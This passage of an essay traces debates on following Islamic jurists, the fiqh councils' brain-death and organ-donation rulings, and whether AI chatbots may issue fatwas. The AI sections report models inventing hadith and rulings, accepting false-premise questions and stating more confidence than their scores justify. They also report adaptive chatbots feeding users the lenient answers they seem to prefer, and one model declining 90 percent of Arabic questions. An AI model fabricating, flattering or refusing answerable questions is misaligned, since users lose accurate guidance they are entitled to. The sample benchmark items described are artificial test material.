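A Hanafi then tells her that the report came through the early scholar al-Zuhri, who didn't recognise it when a later transmitter asked him about it. A hadith specialist replies that only one man mentioned that conversation, and his notes were poor. The Hanafi points out that 'A'isha, the Prophet's widow and the source of the report, arranged her own niece's marriage while the girl's father was away. The specialist says 'A'isha may have made the arrangements and left a male relative to conclude the contract.

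The woman can follow each of these remarks, but she can't tell how much any of them should count, or whether there is a fifth that would settle the question. If her scholar had stopped after the first, she would have thought she was following the proof, when she was really relying on his decision about where to stop. So on a disputed question, ittiba' mostly does move her trust from the ruling to the scholar's presentation of the evidence. It may even leave her worse off than a muqallid, who at least knows that she is relying on someone.

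Some questions are easier for a layperson to check. When Ibn Mas'ud misread the verse on marrying a wife's mother, the man in Kufa could have seen the mistake for himself once someone showed him the words. But jurists seldom disagree for long about texts that clear, so a layperson has the least need to check her mufti on these questions.

Asking for the text behind a ruling also makes a scholar commit himself to something that other scholars can check, even if the layperson can't. If he names a report, she can take it to a second scholar and ask what is wrong with it. The second scholar would have much less to examine if the first had told her only "It is forbidden."

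Another argument for ittiba' doesn't depend on the questioner's ability to judge. Nadwi, in *A Condition for the Mustaftī and a Condition for the Muftī*, observes that medicine works even on an unconscious patient, whereas worship without awareness and intention is not worship. He wants the mufti to explain what the Qur'an and the Prophet said and the wisdom behind it, and the questioner to try to understand, because understanding strengthens her intention. Al-Kiranawi's questions about transmitters don't apply to this argument. It supports explaining prayer better than it supports explaining sales, which are valid whatever the buyer understands. It doesn't let the questioner overrule the mufti, and a defender of taqlid could accept nearly all of it.

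### Where the schools lost authority

Yemen tried al-Shawkani's programme while he was alive. Three successive rulers accepted his judgments and protected him from his opponents, according to Message International, which quotes the historian Bernard Haykel. Haykel found that al-Shawkani planned a hierarchy of officials, trained by his methods, to run the state. Villagers who had relied on the old Zaydi manuals would rely on these officials instead.

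In nineteenth-century India a movement called the Ahl-i Hadith, "the people of hadith", rejected the schools altogether. Its members raised their hands during prayer and said "amen" aloud, which Hanafis did not. Fights broke out in mosques, and some congregations went to British courts to have the newcomers removed. Barbara Metcalf's history of the Hanafi seminary at Deoband, founded in the 1860s, describes how its scholars responded by printing books and answering questions by post, which led ordinary Hanafis to consult muftis more than before. The Ahl-i Hadith also acquired their own muftis and fatwa collections.

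In the courts, legislators gained the most from the attacks on taqlid. For Egypt's family laws of the 1920s, they took rules from whichever jurists suited their purpose. They used a Maliki rule to let a wife seek divorce for harm, which the Hanafi courts had refused, and a 1929 law counted a triple divorce as one, as Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim had wanted. Their opinion reached millions of people through government enactment, though hardly any of them had compared the proofs.

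The events closest to what al-Buti feared happened in Saudi Arabia. Thomas Hegghammer and Stéphane Lacroix traced the group that seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979 to a circle of al-Albani's admirers in Medina, who had rejected the schools and later fell out with the senior scholars. But the attackers acted on the belief, encouraged by dreams, that one of them was the Mahdi, the redeemer many Muslims expect before the end of the world. Al-Albani opposed revolt, and most of his followers kept out of politics.

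Those followers soon came to rely on experts again. Few people can grade a report, so the followers cite al-Albani's gradings, much as a Hanafi cites Abu Hanifa. Al-Albani changed his mind about some reports, and a hostile Jordanian scholar, Hasan al-Saqqaf, filled several volumes with what he considered contradictions. A layperson who had changed how she prayed because of one of those reports would have needed someone to tell her that its grading had changed.

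## The 1960s to today: rulings by councils of jurists

While al-Albani was grading reports in Damascus, Muslims were asking questions that skill with reports could not settle. Suppose a car crash leaves a father on a ventilator with no brain activity, and his family asks a mufti whether he is dead. The answer affects when his wife may remarry, who inherits from him and whether surgeons may take his heart. The mufti cannot answer without some knowledge of neurology. Bank deposits and insurance raise similar difficulties.

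Since the 1960s many jurists have answered such questions by collective ijtihad. A council of jurists studies a question, usually with advice from doctors, economists or other experts, and issues one ruling. In 1964 the first conference of al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy in Cairo proposed that jurists first look for a suitable ruling in any of the existing schools. If they found none, they were to reason together within the schools' principles, and go beyond those principles only if that failed too.

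### Why a council?

King Fahd of Saudi Arabia told the founding conference of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in 1983 that the new questions required more than one person's efforts. He also blamed divisions among Muslims for scholars' reluctance to give a unified answer. The speech appears in the academy's *History of the Academy*.

But a single jurist can ask a doctor for the facts, much as al-Ghazali's mujtahid relied on specialists to tell him which transmitters to trust. In *Organ Donation & Transplantation in Islam*, Butt (2022) describes spending six months on the legal, ethical and medical sides of transplantation before giving his own opinion. As a student in Karachi in 1996, he had been frustrated by his seminary's short stock answer, which told patients they could act on any established fatwa.

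A council still has advantages over a single well-advised jurist. A definition of death affects inheritance, marriage and criminal law, so jurists who have each mastered one area (partial ijtihad) can catch one another's oversights. A jurist who consults one doctor may not know whether other doctors agree. A hospital also needs a single rule for all its patients, which it won't get if each family asks its own mufti.

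These advantages do not require a worldwide council. Bahrudin, Suryanto and Aslam (2020) report Nasution's view that collective ijtihad should be national or local, because only people who understand a country can make rulings for it. That fits al-Qarafi's rule that fatwas based on custom change from place to place.

### The main councils

| Council | Began | Members | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
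| Islamic Research Academy, Cairo | 1961 | Up to 50 scholars, of whom 20 may come from outside Egypt | Al-Azhar and the Egyptian state |
| Islamic Fiqh Council, Mecca | 1977 | A select group of jurists from across the Muslim world | The Muslim World League, which Saudi Arabia set up in 1962 |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy, Jeddah | 1981 | One scholar from each member state, plus others | The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states |
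| European Council for Fatwa and Research, Dublin | 1997 | Mostly scholars living in Europe | The Federation of Islamic Organisations in Europe |

The date for the Mecca council comes from the Muslim World League's *Islamic Fiqh Council*, though some historians put the council's founding in 1973. One of the council's aims is to show that Islamic law is superior to secular law. The Academy in Jeddah has a more diplomatic task that includes coordinating national fatwa bodies and reconciling the schools of law.

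### From research papers to a resolution

The statute that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2020) now uses sets out how it makes a ruling:

1. The secretary-general announces the topics and chooses people to write papers on them. A small executive committee, the Bureau, approves the choices.
2. Members discuss the papers at the annual session. Outside experts may join the discussion but may not vote.
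3. The chairman picks some of the voting members to draft the resolution.
4. The members vote. More than half of them must be present, a simple majority of those voting decides, and the chairman breaks ties.

According to UNHCR's *International Islamic Fiqh Academy*, the academy has more than 65 scholars. If 65 members could vote, 33 could hold a valid meeting, and 17 of those 33 could pass a resolution.

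The work is hurried, but a council doesn't rule on every question it takes up. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2025) reports that its five-day session in Doha that year received 187 papers and brought together more than 230 scholars and experts. The Council passed resolutions on topics from artificial intelligence to mental illness, but postponed its rulings on eating insects and on stunning birds before slaughter.

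A resolution is only a fatwa until a government adopts it and gives it legal force. Jordan's Iftaa' Board, for example, adopted the Academy's brain-death ruling in 1988 and later reaffirmed it. The Academy has nevertheless claimed more authority over time. In a resolution on Islamic finance in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), it calls its rulings a "supreme" reference for member states and Muslims everywhere, and says the boards supervising Islamic banks must follow them.

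### Is the man on the ventilator dead?

Classical jurists recognised death by the end of breathing and heartbeat. A ventilator can keep blood circulating after the brain has stopped working, and Gulf hospitals had many such patients because fatal accidents rose steeply in the 1970s. *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* (Grundmann, 2004) reconstructs the resulting debate from the Academy's journal, which printed the papers and discussions in detail.

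The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up the question of life-support equipment in December 1985. Some points remained unclear, so it postponed the ruling and asked its staff to summarise the studies of a medical organisation in Kuwait (*Life-Support Equipment*, 1985).

Doctors told the jurists that they could diagnose brain death exactly and that nobody recovered from it, since the brain decays quickly once it stops working. Two Jordanian doctors wrote a paper on the conditions for the diagnosis, the qualifications of those who make it and safeguards against misuse. The doctors also argued that families suffered while the life-support machines ran, that other patients needed the beds, and that surgeons needed organs with blood still flowing through them.

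That last argument made some jurists suspicious. They feared that doctors who wanted organs would be careless about the diagnosis, and insisted that the legal consequences of death were for jurists to decide. Some recalled the Companions of the Cave, whom the Qur'an describes as sleeping for centuries before God woke them, and wondered whether a person who seemed dead might return. Al-Salami, a former mufti of Tunisia, instead thought the definition of death should change as knowledge grew.

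Other jurists tried to connect the medical evidence with the traditional belief that death is the soul's departure from the body. In *Can Neuroscience Aid in Establishing an Islamic View of Death*, Ali describes an argument Yasin made in 1986. Yasin compared what medieval scholars, especially Ibn al-Qayyim, had said the soul does with what neuroscientists say the brain does, and concluded that the soul can be said to leave when the brain dies. But doctors can show only that the brain has stopped working. The claim about the soul also depends on how well the two sets of functions match, so a jurist could accept all the neurology and still reject that claim.

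The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled in Amman in October 1986 that a person is legally dead when heart and breathing have stopped irreversibly, or when all brain activity has (*Life-Support Equipment*, 1986). In the second case, doctors may remove the ventilator even if it is still keeping the heart going. Padela and Auda (2020), in *The Moral Status of Organ Donation and Transplantation Within Islamic Law*, quote an extra condition, that the brain "has started to degenerate". Doctors' usual tests for brain death check reflexes and breathing, not degeneration, so on a strict reading the resolution covers fewer patients than doctors declare brain dead.

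A year later the Muslim World League's council met in Mecca and considered the Academy's resolution, along with evidence from the Saudi health ministry and from specialists. It ruled that doctors may remove the ventilator if three specialists agree that all brain function has permanently stopped. But the patient is not legally dead until heartbeat and breathing stop completely after the ventilator is removed.

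Both councils let doctors turn off the ventilator, though they disagreed about when the patient dies. The League's council can't have rejected the diagnosis of brain death, since it let doctors act on it. According to *Islamic ethical perspectives on life sustaining treatments*, some jurists who denied that brain death was real death still accepted limits on treatment because the patient's condition was irreversible.

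### What the family could do

Suppose specialists find on Monday that the father's brain has irreversibly stopped and begun to decay. His son, injured in the same crash, dies on Tuesday. On Wednesday the family lets the specialists remove the father's ventilator, which both councils permit, and his heart stops within minutes.

Under the Academy's ruling, the father died first, so the son inherited from him and that share goes to the son's heirs. Under the League's ruling, the son died first and inherits nothing from his father. In that case, if the father has another living son, the classical rules give the dead son's children no share of their grandfather's estate.

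If the father had agreed to donate his heart, surgeons who removed it on Tuesday would be taking it from a dead donor under the Academy's ruling, but killing him under the League council's.

Al-Nawawi let a layperson choose freely between conflicting fatwas, which would allow the family to donate. Ibn al-Salah would have them ask a third mufti and, if none was available, treat the donation as forbidden. They could do that by waiting until the heart stopped, though a patient who needed the organ might then die. The inheritance case has no cautious option, because either the grandchildren or their uncle must lose, so the heirs would need a judge.

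In practice, governments often made the choice. Grundmann reports that surgeons in Saudi Arabia transplanted 274 organs from brain-dead patients in 1995, even though the council in Mecca did not count such patients as dead. When he wrote, opposition from influential jurists had kept brain death out of Egyptian law. The European Council for Fatwa and Research accepted the Academy's ruling in 2000, the year it issued the fatwa on organ donation that Ghaly (2011) analyses.

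### The North American fatwa of 2018

The Fiqh Council of North America, an independent body of Sunni and Shi'i scholars, took up organ donation partly because organ procurement organisations asked for help. Muslim families usually refused to donate, often for religious reasons. In *Reaching Consensus on Organ Donation*, a report on a 2016 forum, the council's chairman says the question requires ijtihad because no verse or hadith addresses it directly.

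At that forum, council members heard from transplant staff, donor families, clinicians and chaplains. They attended another meeting that December, and the council's director took part in a mock debate in July 2017. The full council met in October 2017 and September 2018. Padela, a physician and bioethicist, answered medical questions and helped revise the draft that Auda and another member, Jamal Badawi, had written. The council unanimously approved the revised draft in December 2018.

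The fatwa permits organ donation in principle and calls it an act of charity if the intention is good. Donors must give their own consent and may not sell their organs. A living donor may give a kidney or part of a liver if the risk is acceptable. The council forbids the donation of eggs, sperm and the uterus, and suspends judgment on face transplants.

Because doctors were divided over brain death, and so were jurists, the council took a precautionary approach. It allows donation after death only once heart and breathing have stopped, and it asks scholars to do more research. A survey of 255 Muslim physicians in the United States, cited in *Islamic Perspectives on Brain Death* (Padela and Rashid, 2023), supports the council's point about doctors. About half of the respondents did not regard brain death as death.

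The long consultation could have biased the result, since organ procurement staff helped to shape it and a federal grant for informing Muslims about living donation paid for part of Padela's time. But the council refused to accept brain death, although accepting it would have made more and better organs available. Butt, working alone in Britain, also limited donation after death to patients whose hearts had stopped. The council's work therefore seems to have contributed less to the conclusion on this point than to the conclusion's standing among American Muslims.

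### Governments, votes and hidden dissent

Critics often say that governments control the councils. The Egyptian president appoints the members of al-Azhar's academy. In 1965 the academy condemned interest on every kind of loan as usury, but in 2002 it approved fixed returns on bank deposits. Opponents suspected that it was serving the state's banks. Its defenders answered that depositors were investing through the bank, not lending to it.

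Each member state nominates a scholar to the Academy in Jeddah, and the states fund it. Its statute promises full independence, but a member could reasonably read one of its rules as a warning. Two-thirds of the voting members at a meeting can expel a colleague for publishing an opinion that weakens "the Islamic position" on a general Muslim cause, unless he retracts it.

The Bureau may, however, ask a state for a different candidate, and up to a third of the members come from outside the member states. The brain-death rulings also give some evidence of independence. The League's council met in Saudi Arabia and refused to recognise brain death two years after the kingdom had founded a national transplant centre. But this is a mild test of independence, because a government can tolerate disagreement about brain death more easily than disagreement about war or its own legitimacy.

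Critics also complain that people mistake a majority for a consensus. The Academy made its 1986 decision by majority, with a few persistent objectors. When it discussed transplants in 1988, Muhammad al-Bar announced that Muslim scholars had reached a consensus on brain death, but other participants rejected the claim. Even a unanimous council falls far short of the classical consensus of all qualified jurists. For example, Padela and Auda thank just eighteen members of the North American council by name.

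Supporters can defend a council's rulings without claiming consensus. Padela and Auda treat a council's conclusions as probable, like those of any ijtihad, and say that a person may follow another view. The view of a majority that has heard from doctors and argued for days is better evidence than one mufti's hurried opinion. How much better depends on whether the members judged for themselves, because seventeen votes based on the same two papers add little evidence beyond the papers themselves. In *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, Ahmad (2026) describes a more radical objection from some jurists, who hold that no vote should settle when the soul leaves the body, because the Qur'an gives people little knowledge of the soul.

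The councils are also slow. Germany recognised brain death in 1968, eighteen years before the Academy did, and families had to decide about ventilators in the meantime. But a quick answer can mislead people. Kuwait's ministry of religious affairs allowed doctors to switch off the ventilators of brain-dead patients in 1981 and withdrew its approval three years later because it doubted the diagnosis. In 1985 the Academy postponed its ruling by only ten months.

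The hardest complaint to answer is that laypeople cannot see who disagreed. The Academy's brain-death resolution gives no vote count, reasons or minority opinion. A scholar can find the arguments in the Academy's journal, but the League's council did not publish its debate. This matters most to a family choosing between the two rulings, because a narrow vote would give them a reason to ask someone else.

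Councils could fix much of this by publishing the vote and a short dissent with each resolution. The North American council partly did so by listing the rival views on brain death in its fatwa before giving its own. Readers who rely on summaries can still go wrong. Ahmad writes that the council accepted brain death, so a family who read only his article would believe that the council had approved the donation it ruled out.

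## 2019 to 2026: may an AI system issue a fatwa?

Many Muslims now get summaries of Islamic law from chatbots. These run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in the writing they were trained on and answer questions about marriage as readily as questions about cooking. Religious authorities have had to decide whether laypeople may act on the answers.

### Services that give approved answers

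Some religious offices automated fatwas before large language models were common. In 2019 Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, which answered a fixed set of frequent questions by chat. According to *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026), the department and the UAE Fatwa Council have since added automated answers by app, WhatsApp and text message. In Saudi Arabia, robots at the Grand Mosque in Mecca answer pilgrims in several languages and can start a video call with a scholar. The robots use only fatwas that scholars have already checked and pass all other questions to a live scholar, according to *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

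These services resemble al-Nawawi's man with one or two books, who could read out the answer to a person's exact question but could not draw an analogy. It is difficult to recognise whether an approved answer fits the exact question. Suppose the woman who married without her guardian asks such a service whether she is married, and the approved answer assumes that the groom is a suitable match. Unless the software checks that assumption, she may get an otherwise correct fatwa that does not apply to her marriage. Passing doubtful cases to a scholar solves most of this problem, but only if the software can identify them.

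Commercial chatbots go well beyond approved answers. Ahmad's survey covers more than a dozen of them. The prayer app Muslim Pro includes Ask AiDeen, which gives fatwa-style guidance with citations. SheikhGPT's makers present it as a virtual scholar and disclose little about its sources, while Ansari Chat's makers have published its code. Many people ask a general chatbot not designed for religious questions.

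### Egypt's fatwa 8784

In 2025 someone told Dar al-Ifta al-Misriyyah, Egypt's official fatwa office, that they often used several AI applications to get religious rulings, and asked whether this was allowed. On 22 September, Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad ruled in fatwa 8784, *The Ruling on Using AI Applications to Seek a Fatwa* (2025), that a person may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa.

His reason is that no program has "so far" matched the flexibility of a human who has all the learning that fatwas require and considers how a ruling varies with time, place and the circumstances of each case. He accepts that some applications perform certain tasks as well as human experts, but says those tasks are far removed from giving fatwas.

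Ayyad also sets out a principle that makes "so far" important. He argues that using AI is lawful by default, because God has put everything in the heavens and the earth at people's service (Qur'an 45:13) and has pardoned what He left unmentioned. Each particular use then takes the same ruling as its purpose. Ayyad cites Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, the thirteenth-century Shafi'i who denied that the gate of ijtihad had closed, for the maxim that a ruling comes and goes with its cause. If the cause of this ban is that programs aren't yet good enough, the ban should lapse once they are. However, the fatwa also discusses the conditions a mufti must meet, and if a program can never meet one of them, the ban would outlast any improvement in the software.

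The ruling concerns only a layperson who wants a fatwa to act on, and is not a general ban on AI. In July 2026 Egypt's Grand Mufti called AI a tool that assists people without replacing them, according to the newspaper Akhbar el-Yom (2026).

The questioner may have hoped to catch mistakes by asking several applications. Doing so probably catches some, but programs that learned from the same websites can share an error, just as seventy witnesses can if they all studied under one teacher.

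Elmahjub and colleagues report that Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots from issuing fatwas because they lack a human mufti's wisdom and intuition. The article they cite for this seems, from its title, to be about Dubai and Egypt, so their report is weaker evidence than Ayyad's own text.

### The Academy's resolution, and a rule it does not contain

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the council of jurists in Jeddah, discussed AI at its session in Doha in May 2025. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its Council permits people to develop and use AI on six conditions:

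1. The purpose, use, funding and results must be lawful.
2. The AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

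The Council also recommended further symposiums and a study of whether AI could have legal personality. In April 2026 its secretary-general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, chaired a session on coexistence in the age of AI at a conference in Fez, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy reported.

The resolution does not mention fatwas or muftis, but Elmahjub and colleagues write that the Academy wants qualified scholars to vet whatever AI produces on religious matters. They cite a press report, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Second Day of Fiqh Academy's 26th Session Explores New Frontiers* (2025), which they consulted in July 2025. The Academy's English page with the resolution is dated 20 November, four months later.

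The second day had five sessions, on childcare, technology, economics and ijtihad, according to The Peninsula's *Fiqh Academy conference explores contemporary issues on the second day* (2025). The Academy makes rulings by voting on a written text, and vetting is not among the six conditions, though someone may well have called for it in one of these sessions. One could reasonably infer it from the conditions about preventing harm and using AI honestly, at least for chatbots that invent sayings of the Prophet, but the Council did not make that inference.

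### Faults that better software could reduce

Most objections to AI fatwas concern the quality of the answers. *Bolehkah kecerdasan buatan menjadi mufti?* ("Can artificial intelligence become a mufti?"), a 2026 opinion article in Utusan Malaysia, warns that AI can produce plausible but inaccurate information. Ahmad writes that a model may invent a verse, misquote the Prophet or present a weak report as a sound one. It may also mix Sunni with Shi'i law, or one Sunni school with another, without telling the user. It may give a single confident answer to a question on which jurists have always disagreed. A user then can't distinguish an invented ruling from a contested but well-established one.

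Ahmad also worries about chatbots that adapt to their users, because someone who seems to like lenient answers may get more of them. Jurists forbade laypeople to collect the easiest ruling from each school, but an adaptive chatbot could do this for them without their ever deciding to.

Developers can reduce these faults by making the software search a library of checked texts, show the passage it used and name the school of law. Human muftis also misremember reports and misread questions, so errors alone do not disqualify a machine.

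The same is true of missing context. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues write in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) that a competent system must identify what a question leaves out and ask about it, as al-Nawawi told muftis to do. A mufti who answers by post, like an AI system, never sees the questioner. Local custom is harder for software. Al-Nawawi would not let an outsider rule on a broken oath without knowing how the townspeople used words, and a model's training data, drawn from writing from everywhere, may not show whether people in one town call fish "meat". The system could ask the man who swore the oath, but he has a stake in the answer.

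Ahmad proposes that chatbots show the range of authoritative opinions where jurists disagree. But al-Nawawi held that "there is a difference of opinion on this" is no answer, because the questioner needs something to act on. If a chatbot lists the Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings on the woman's marriage, she learns that the schools disagree but not whether to stay with her husband. The chatbot would be useful as a reference, but she would still need a mufti.

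### Accountability, intention and uprightness

Other objections would apply even if every answer an AI gave were correct. Atif and colleagues point out that "ijtihad" literally means striving to the utmost, and that a jurist who errs after a sincere effort still earns a reward. A machine might reproduce the jurist's conclusions without intention or effort. Elmahjub and colleagues add that a mufti must be upright and conscious of God. Ahmad stresses that whoever issues a ruling is accountable for it to the community and to God, while responsibility for a chatbot's answer is spread among developers, institutions and the people who chose its data.

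Elmahjub and colleagues call the view that machines cannot replace muftis a "contemporary and classical scholarly consensus". That overstates the evidence, because the classical authors they cite, such as al-Nawawi and Ibn al-Qayyim, were writing about human muftis. Their conditions exclude a machine if read literally, but the purpose behind each condition may not.

A mufti's uprightness assures the questioner that he has honestly reported reasoning she can't inspect. If that is the only reason for requiring it, a long record of answers checked by scholars might be an adequate substitute for a chatbot. A chatbot can't take bribes, but the company that runs it has its own interests, which she can't inspect either. If the mufti's office requires uprightness regardless of its use to her, no record would be enough.

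A mufti's intention and effort affect both his own reward and the layperson's excuse for acting on a wrong fatwa. She is excused because she asked "those who know", as the law told her to. To extend this excuse to someone who asked a chatbot, a jurist would have to argue either that software belongs among those who know or that the user was really consulting the scholars whose words it repeats. The second argument is much easier to make for Virtual Ifta than for a general chatbot.

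Accountability to other people is a more practical problem. The office that runs a service can put its name to the answers and correct them. If it keeps records, it could even do better than human muftis by notifying everyone who received a ruling it later withdrew. Ibn Mas'ud had to go back to Kufa and look for the one man he had misled. The scholars who approved the software's answers would be accountable to God for them, although the software itself can't be.

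These objections are therefore strongest against a system that works out new rulings. A book has no intention or uprightness either, yet al-Nawawi allowed a layperson who could not reach a mufti to act on an exact answer from a trustworthy book. This explains how Dubai can offer automated fatwas while Egypt's mufti forbids people to rely on AI applications. Dubai's service repeats what muftis have decided, whereas a general chatbot may be repeating a ruling, combining several or making one up. Ibn al-Salah told a man who passed on al-Shafi'i's rulings to say that they were al-Shafi'i's. If a chatbot can't reliably say whose ruling it is repeating, the user can't be sure whom, if anyone, she is following.

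### AI as a jurist's assistant, and the Twelver position

Supporters of AI in Islamic law mostly want it to assist scholars. Elmahjub and colleagues accept it for research and retrieving texts. Ahmad recommends that boards of jurists advise developers, review updates and have a way to correct wrong answers.

Al-Ghazali already let a mujtahid look up reports in a collection and take a specialist's word about transmitters, so a jurist who searches a digital library is doing nothing new. But al-Ghazali also asked for a corrected copy, and a tool that invents reports is worse than a carelessly copied book. A jurist who opens the original to see whether a report is there can use such a tool more safely than the many laypeople who can't check.

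Some Twelver clerics have been keen on this use. Mohammad Ghotbi, who headed a technology centre in Qom, said in 2023 that robots could not replace senior clerics but could help one issue a fatwa in five hours instead of fifty days. Elmahjub and colleagues quote only the first part of this statement and present it as a warning. Other Shi'i writers are more worried. Ahmad cites Latifi (2024) for the concern that AI may undermine scholars' authority to interpret the law.

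Under Sistani's rules a machine could not be a marja', since a marja' must be a living, adult, male Twelver, among other things. But a follower may learn her marja's rulings from his manual, and software could search the manual for her. It would have to quote him exactly, because a paraphrase could easily drop the phrase "based on precaution", which may leave her free to follow the next most learned jurist on that ruling. It would also have to keep each jurist's rulings separate. WisQu, a chatbot for Shi'i users, draws on the Qur'an, hadith and several sources of Shi'i law, which may suit a student, but a follower of Sistani needs Sistani's answer. When a marja' dies, the software should stop offering his rulings to people who were not already following him.

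### Tests of models from 2024 and 2025

Tests of AI models can help settle whether the first group of objections still holds. Atif and colleagues tested six models on 120 questions about the rulings of the four Sunni schools, mostly on worship but also on marriage and divorce. Each question had four answers, one per school, and was written in both Arabic and English, which made 960 items. One question asks whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Abu Hanifa and Malik said no, while al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal said yes because the Prophet had prayed that way for the ruler of Ethiopia.

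OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in English, where 46 percent of its answers were fully correct, 38 percent partly correct and 17 percent wrong. In Arabic, the language of the sources, only 28 percent were fully correct. It did better on Hanafi law (56 percent in English) than on Maliki law (37 percent), possibly because more Hanafi fatwas are online.

GPT-4o had also drafted the questions and reference answers from an encyclopedia of law, and it marked the test. People corrected the drafts, and their own marks agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, though less well in Arabic. An answer could lose points for adding relevant information.

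The researchers then tested three of the models on a tenth of the questions, twelve per school in each language, and told them to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. In Arabic, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 percent of the questions and got about 1 percent wrong. In English, it declined 20 percent and got 40 percent wrong, while GPT-4o declined none and got about 45 percent wrong. Elmahjub and colleagues later cited Gemini's 90 percent refusal rate without mentioning that it applied only to Arabic.

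In one famous account, Malik declined to answer two-thirds of the questions he was asked, so there is respectable precedent for refusing often. But al-Nawawi also made answering a collective duty, and a mufti who turned away nine people in ten would leave most of that duty to others. The English results are more worrying because the same instruction had little effect.

Elmahjub and colleagues built a broader test. An expert in Islamic law wrote 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts spanning seven schools and twelve centuries, and the team turned them into 718 items of thirteen kinds. The models had to do such things as name a book's author, list the conditions of a contract, give the reason behind a rule or apply a rule to a new case. They had to answer in English without searching for sources.

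The team also wrote 51 questions with a false premise. One is based on the false claim that a marriage needs four male witnesses, and asks what happens if only three attend. Another describes a book by the Hanafi jurist al-Kasani as a major Maliki work. The table shows the models' results after they were given a few worked examples.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | False premises accepted, out of 51 |
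|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 21% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 19% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 28% | 4 |
| Grok-4 | 62% | 28% | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 34% | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 38% | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 32% | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 59% | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 57% | 37 |

No model declined to answer more than 4 percent of the time. The best ones rejected most false premises, but five of the nine models accepted more than 40 percent of them (the paper's abstract says six). Laypeople often misunderstand the law they are asking about, so accepting false premises is a serious weakness in the poorer models.

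The models were worse at giving exact lists than broad explanations. GPT-5 explained the reason for a rule correctly 78 percent of the time, but listed the conditions of a contract correctly only 47 percent of the time, and someone needs those conditions to check whether her marriage is valid.

The overall score is the average of the scores on the thirteen kinds of task, so five questions comparing jurists' views count for as much as 267 questions about whether a named book discusses a topic. One more correct answer among those five would raise a model's overall score by about 1.5 percentage points, so GPT-5's two-point lead over Claude means little.

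The "hallucinated" column also counts every wrong answer as an invention, and some of the answers it counts may be correct. In the paper's own example, Claude was asked for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. Its answer included the availability of the goods and a stated place of delivery. The markers called both fabricated because neither appears in the reference answer, but both are in al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi manual. It reports that Abu Hanifa required the parties to name the place if the goods are costly to carry, and it says the goods must be available from the contract until delivery. One example can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that the column overstates how much the models made up.

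### Newer models and three professors

AI systems did better on the most recent of these tests. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) has 3,465 questions in Arabic, based on 35 works in seven fields, including law, legal theory and hadith. One of the works is al-Ghazali's *al-Mustasfa*. A typical law question asks whether, in the stronger Shafi'i view, a husband may appoint one wife as his agent to divorce another. The team tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 out of 100 and GPT-5.1 scored 83.

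Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without consulting any books:

| | All 148 questions | Multiple choice | Questions on a supplied passage | Open questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 75 | 88 | 63 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90 | 100 | 93 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 87 | 92 | 67 |

Gemini's lead is large overall but small on open questions answered from memory, which are the closest to what a layperson asks. The professors also had to answer outside their own specialities. Their low score on the supplied passages is surprising, since reading such texts is their job. AI models marked those answers and may have favoured the long, complete answers that other models tend to write. A Gemini model also helped draft the questions, though the researchers edited them and three professors reviewed them.

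Even so, the results weaken Ayyad's "so far", at least for book learning. A model that matches professors from memory has much of the knowledge that a transmitter of school doctrine needs. It does less well at recognising its limits. On open questions answered from memory, GPT-5.1's stated confidence averaged 25 points higher than its marks.

The test also included *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a system built to ground its answers in Islamic sources. It scored 62 on open questions from memory, while a general model from the same Qatari project scored 37. Grounding therefore seems to help a good deal, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 without it, so a specialised system isn't always the safer choice. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, similarly reports that the general model Qwen2.5-72B did best on inheritance questions, ahead of the Arabic models.

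### What the tests leave out

None of these tests covers the models that people were using in late 2026. The newest systems tested were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025. Scores had been rising quickly, so later models probably do better, but they may not have improved equally at every task. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has a public leaderboard to which people can add new models. However, its 10,013 questions are all multiple choice, while laypeople ask muftis questions without supplying possible answers.

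The researchers also wrote questions with definite answers so that they could mark the responses. This excludes much of a mufti's work. The works on law in *IslamicTurathBench* are all by Shafi'i authors, so a high score there shows little about how a model would answer a Hanafi. Most of the questions also included all the facts needed to answer them, whereas people tend to leave out the fact that decides their case.

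A better test would give practising muftis and current models the same unedited questions from laypeople, let both look things up, and have jurists mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Some questions should be too new for any book to answer. The markers should also record whether the mufti or model asked for missing facts before answering, which for the woman who married without her guardian could include which school she follows and whether her husband was a suitable match.

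## What the rules suggest about deferring to AI moral advice

People also ask chatbots moral questions that they don't expect religious law to settle. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), which reviews research on AI advice, people who talked with an AI for twenty minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. They often can't check whether the advice is good, so they face a secular version of the layperson's problem.

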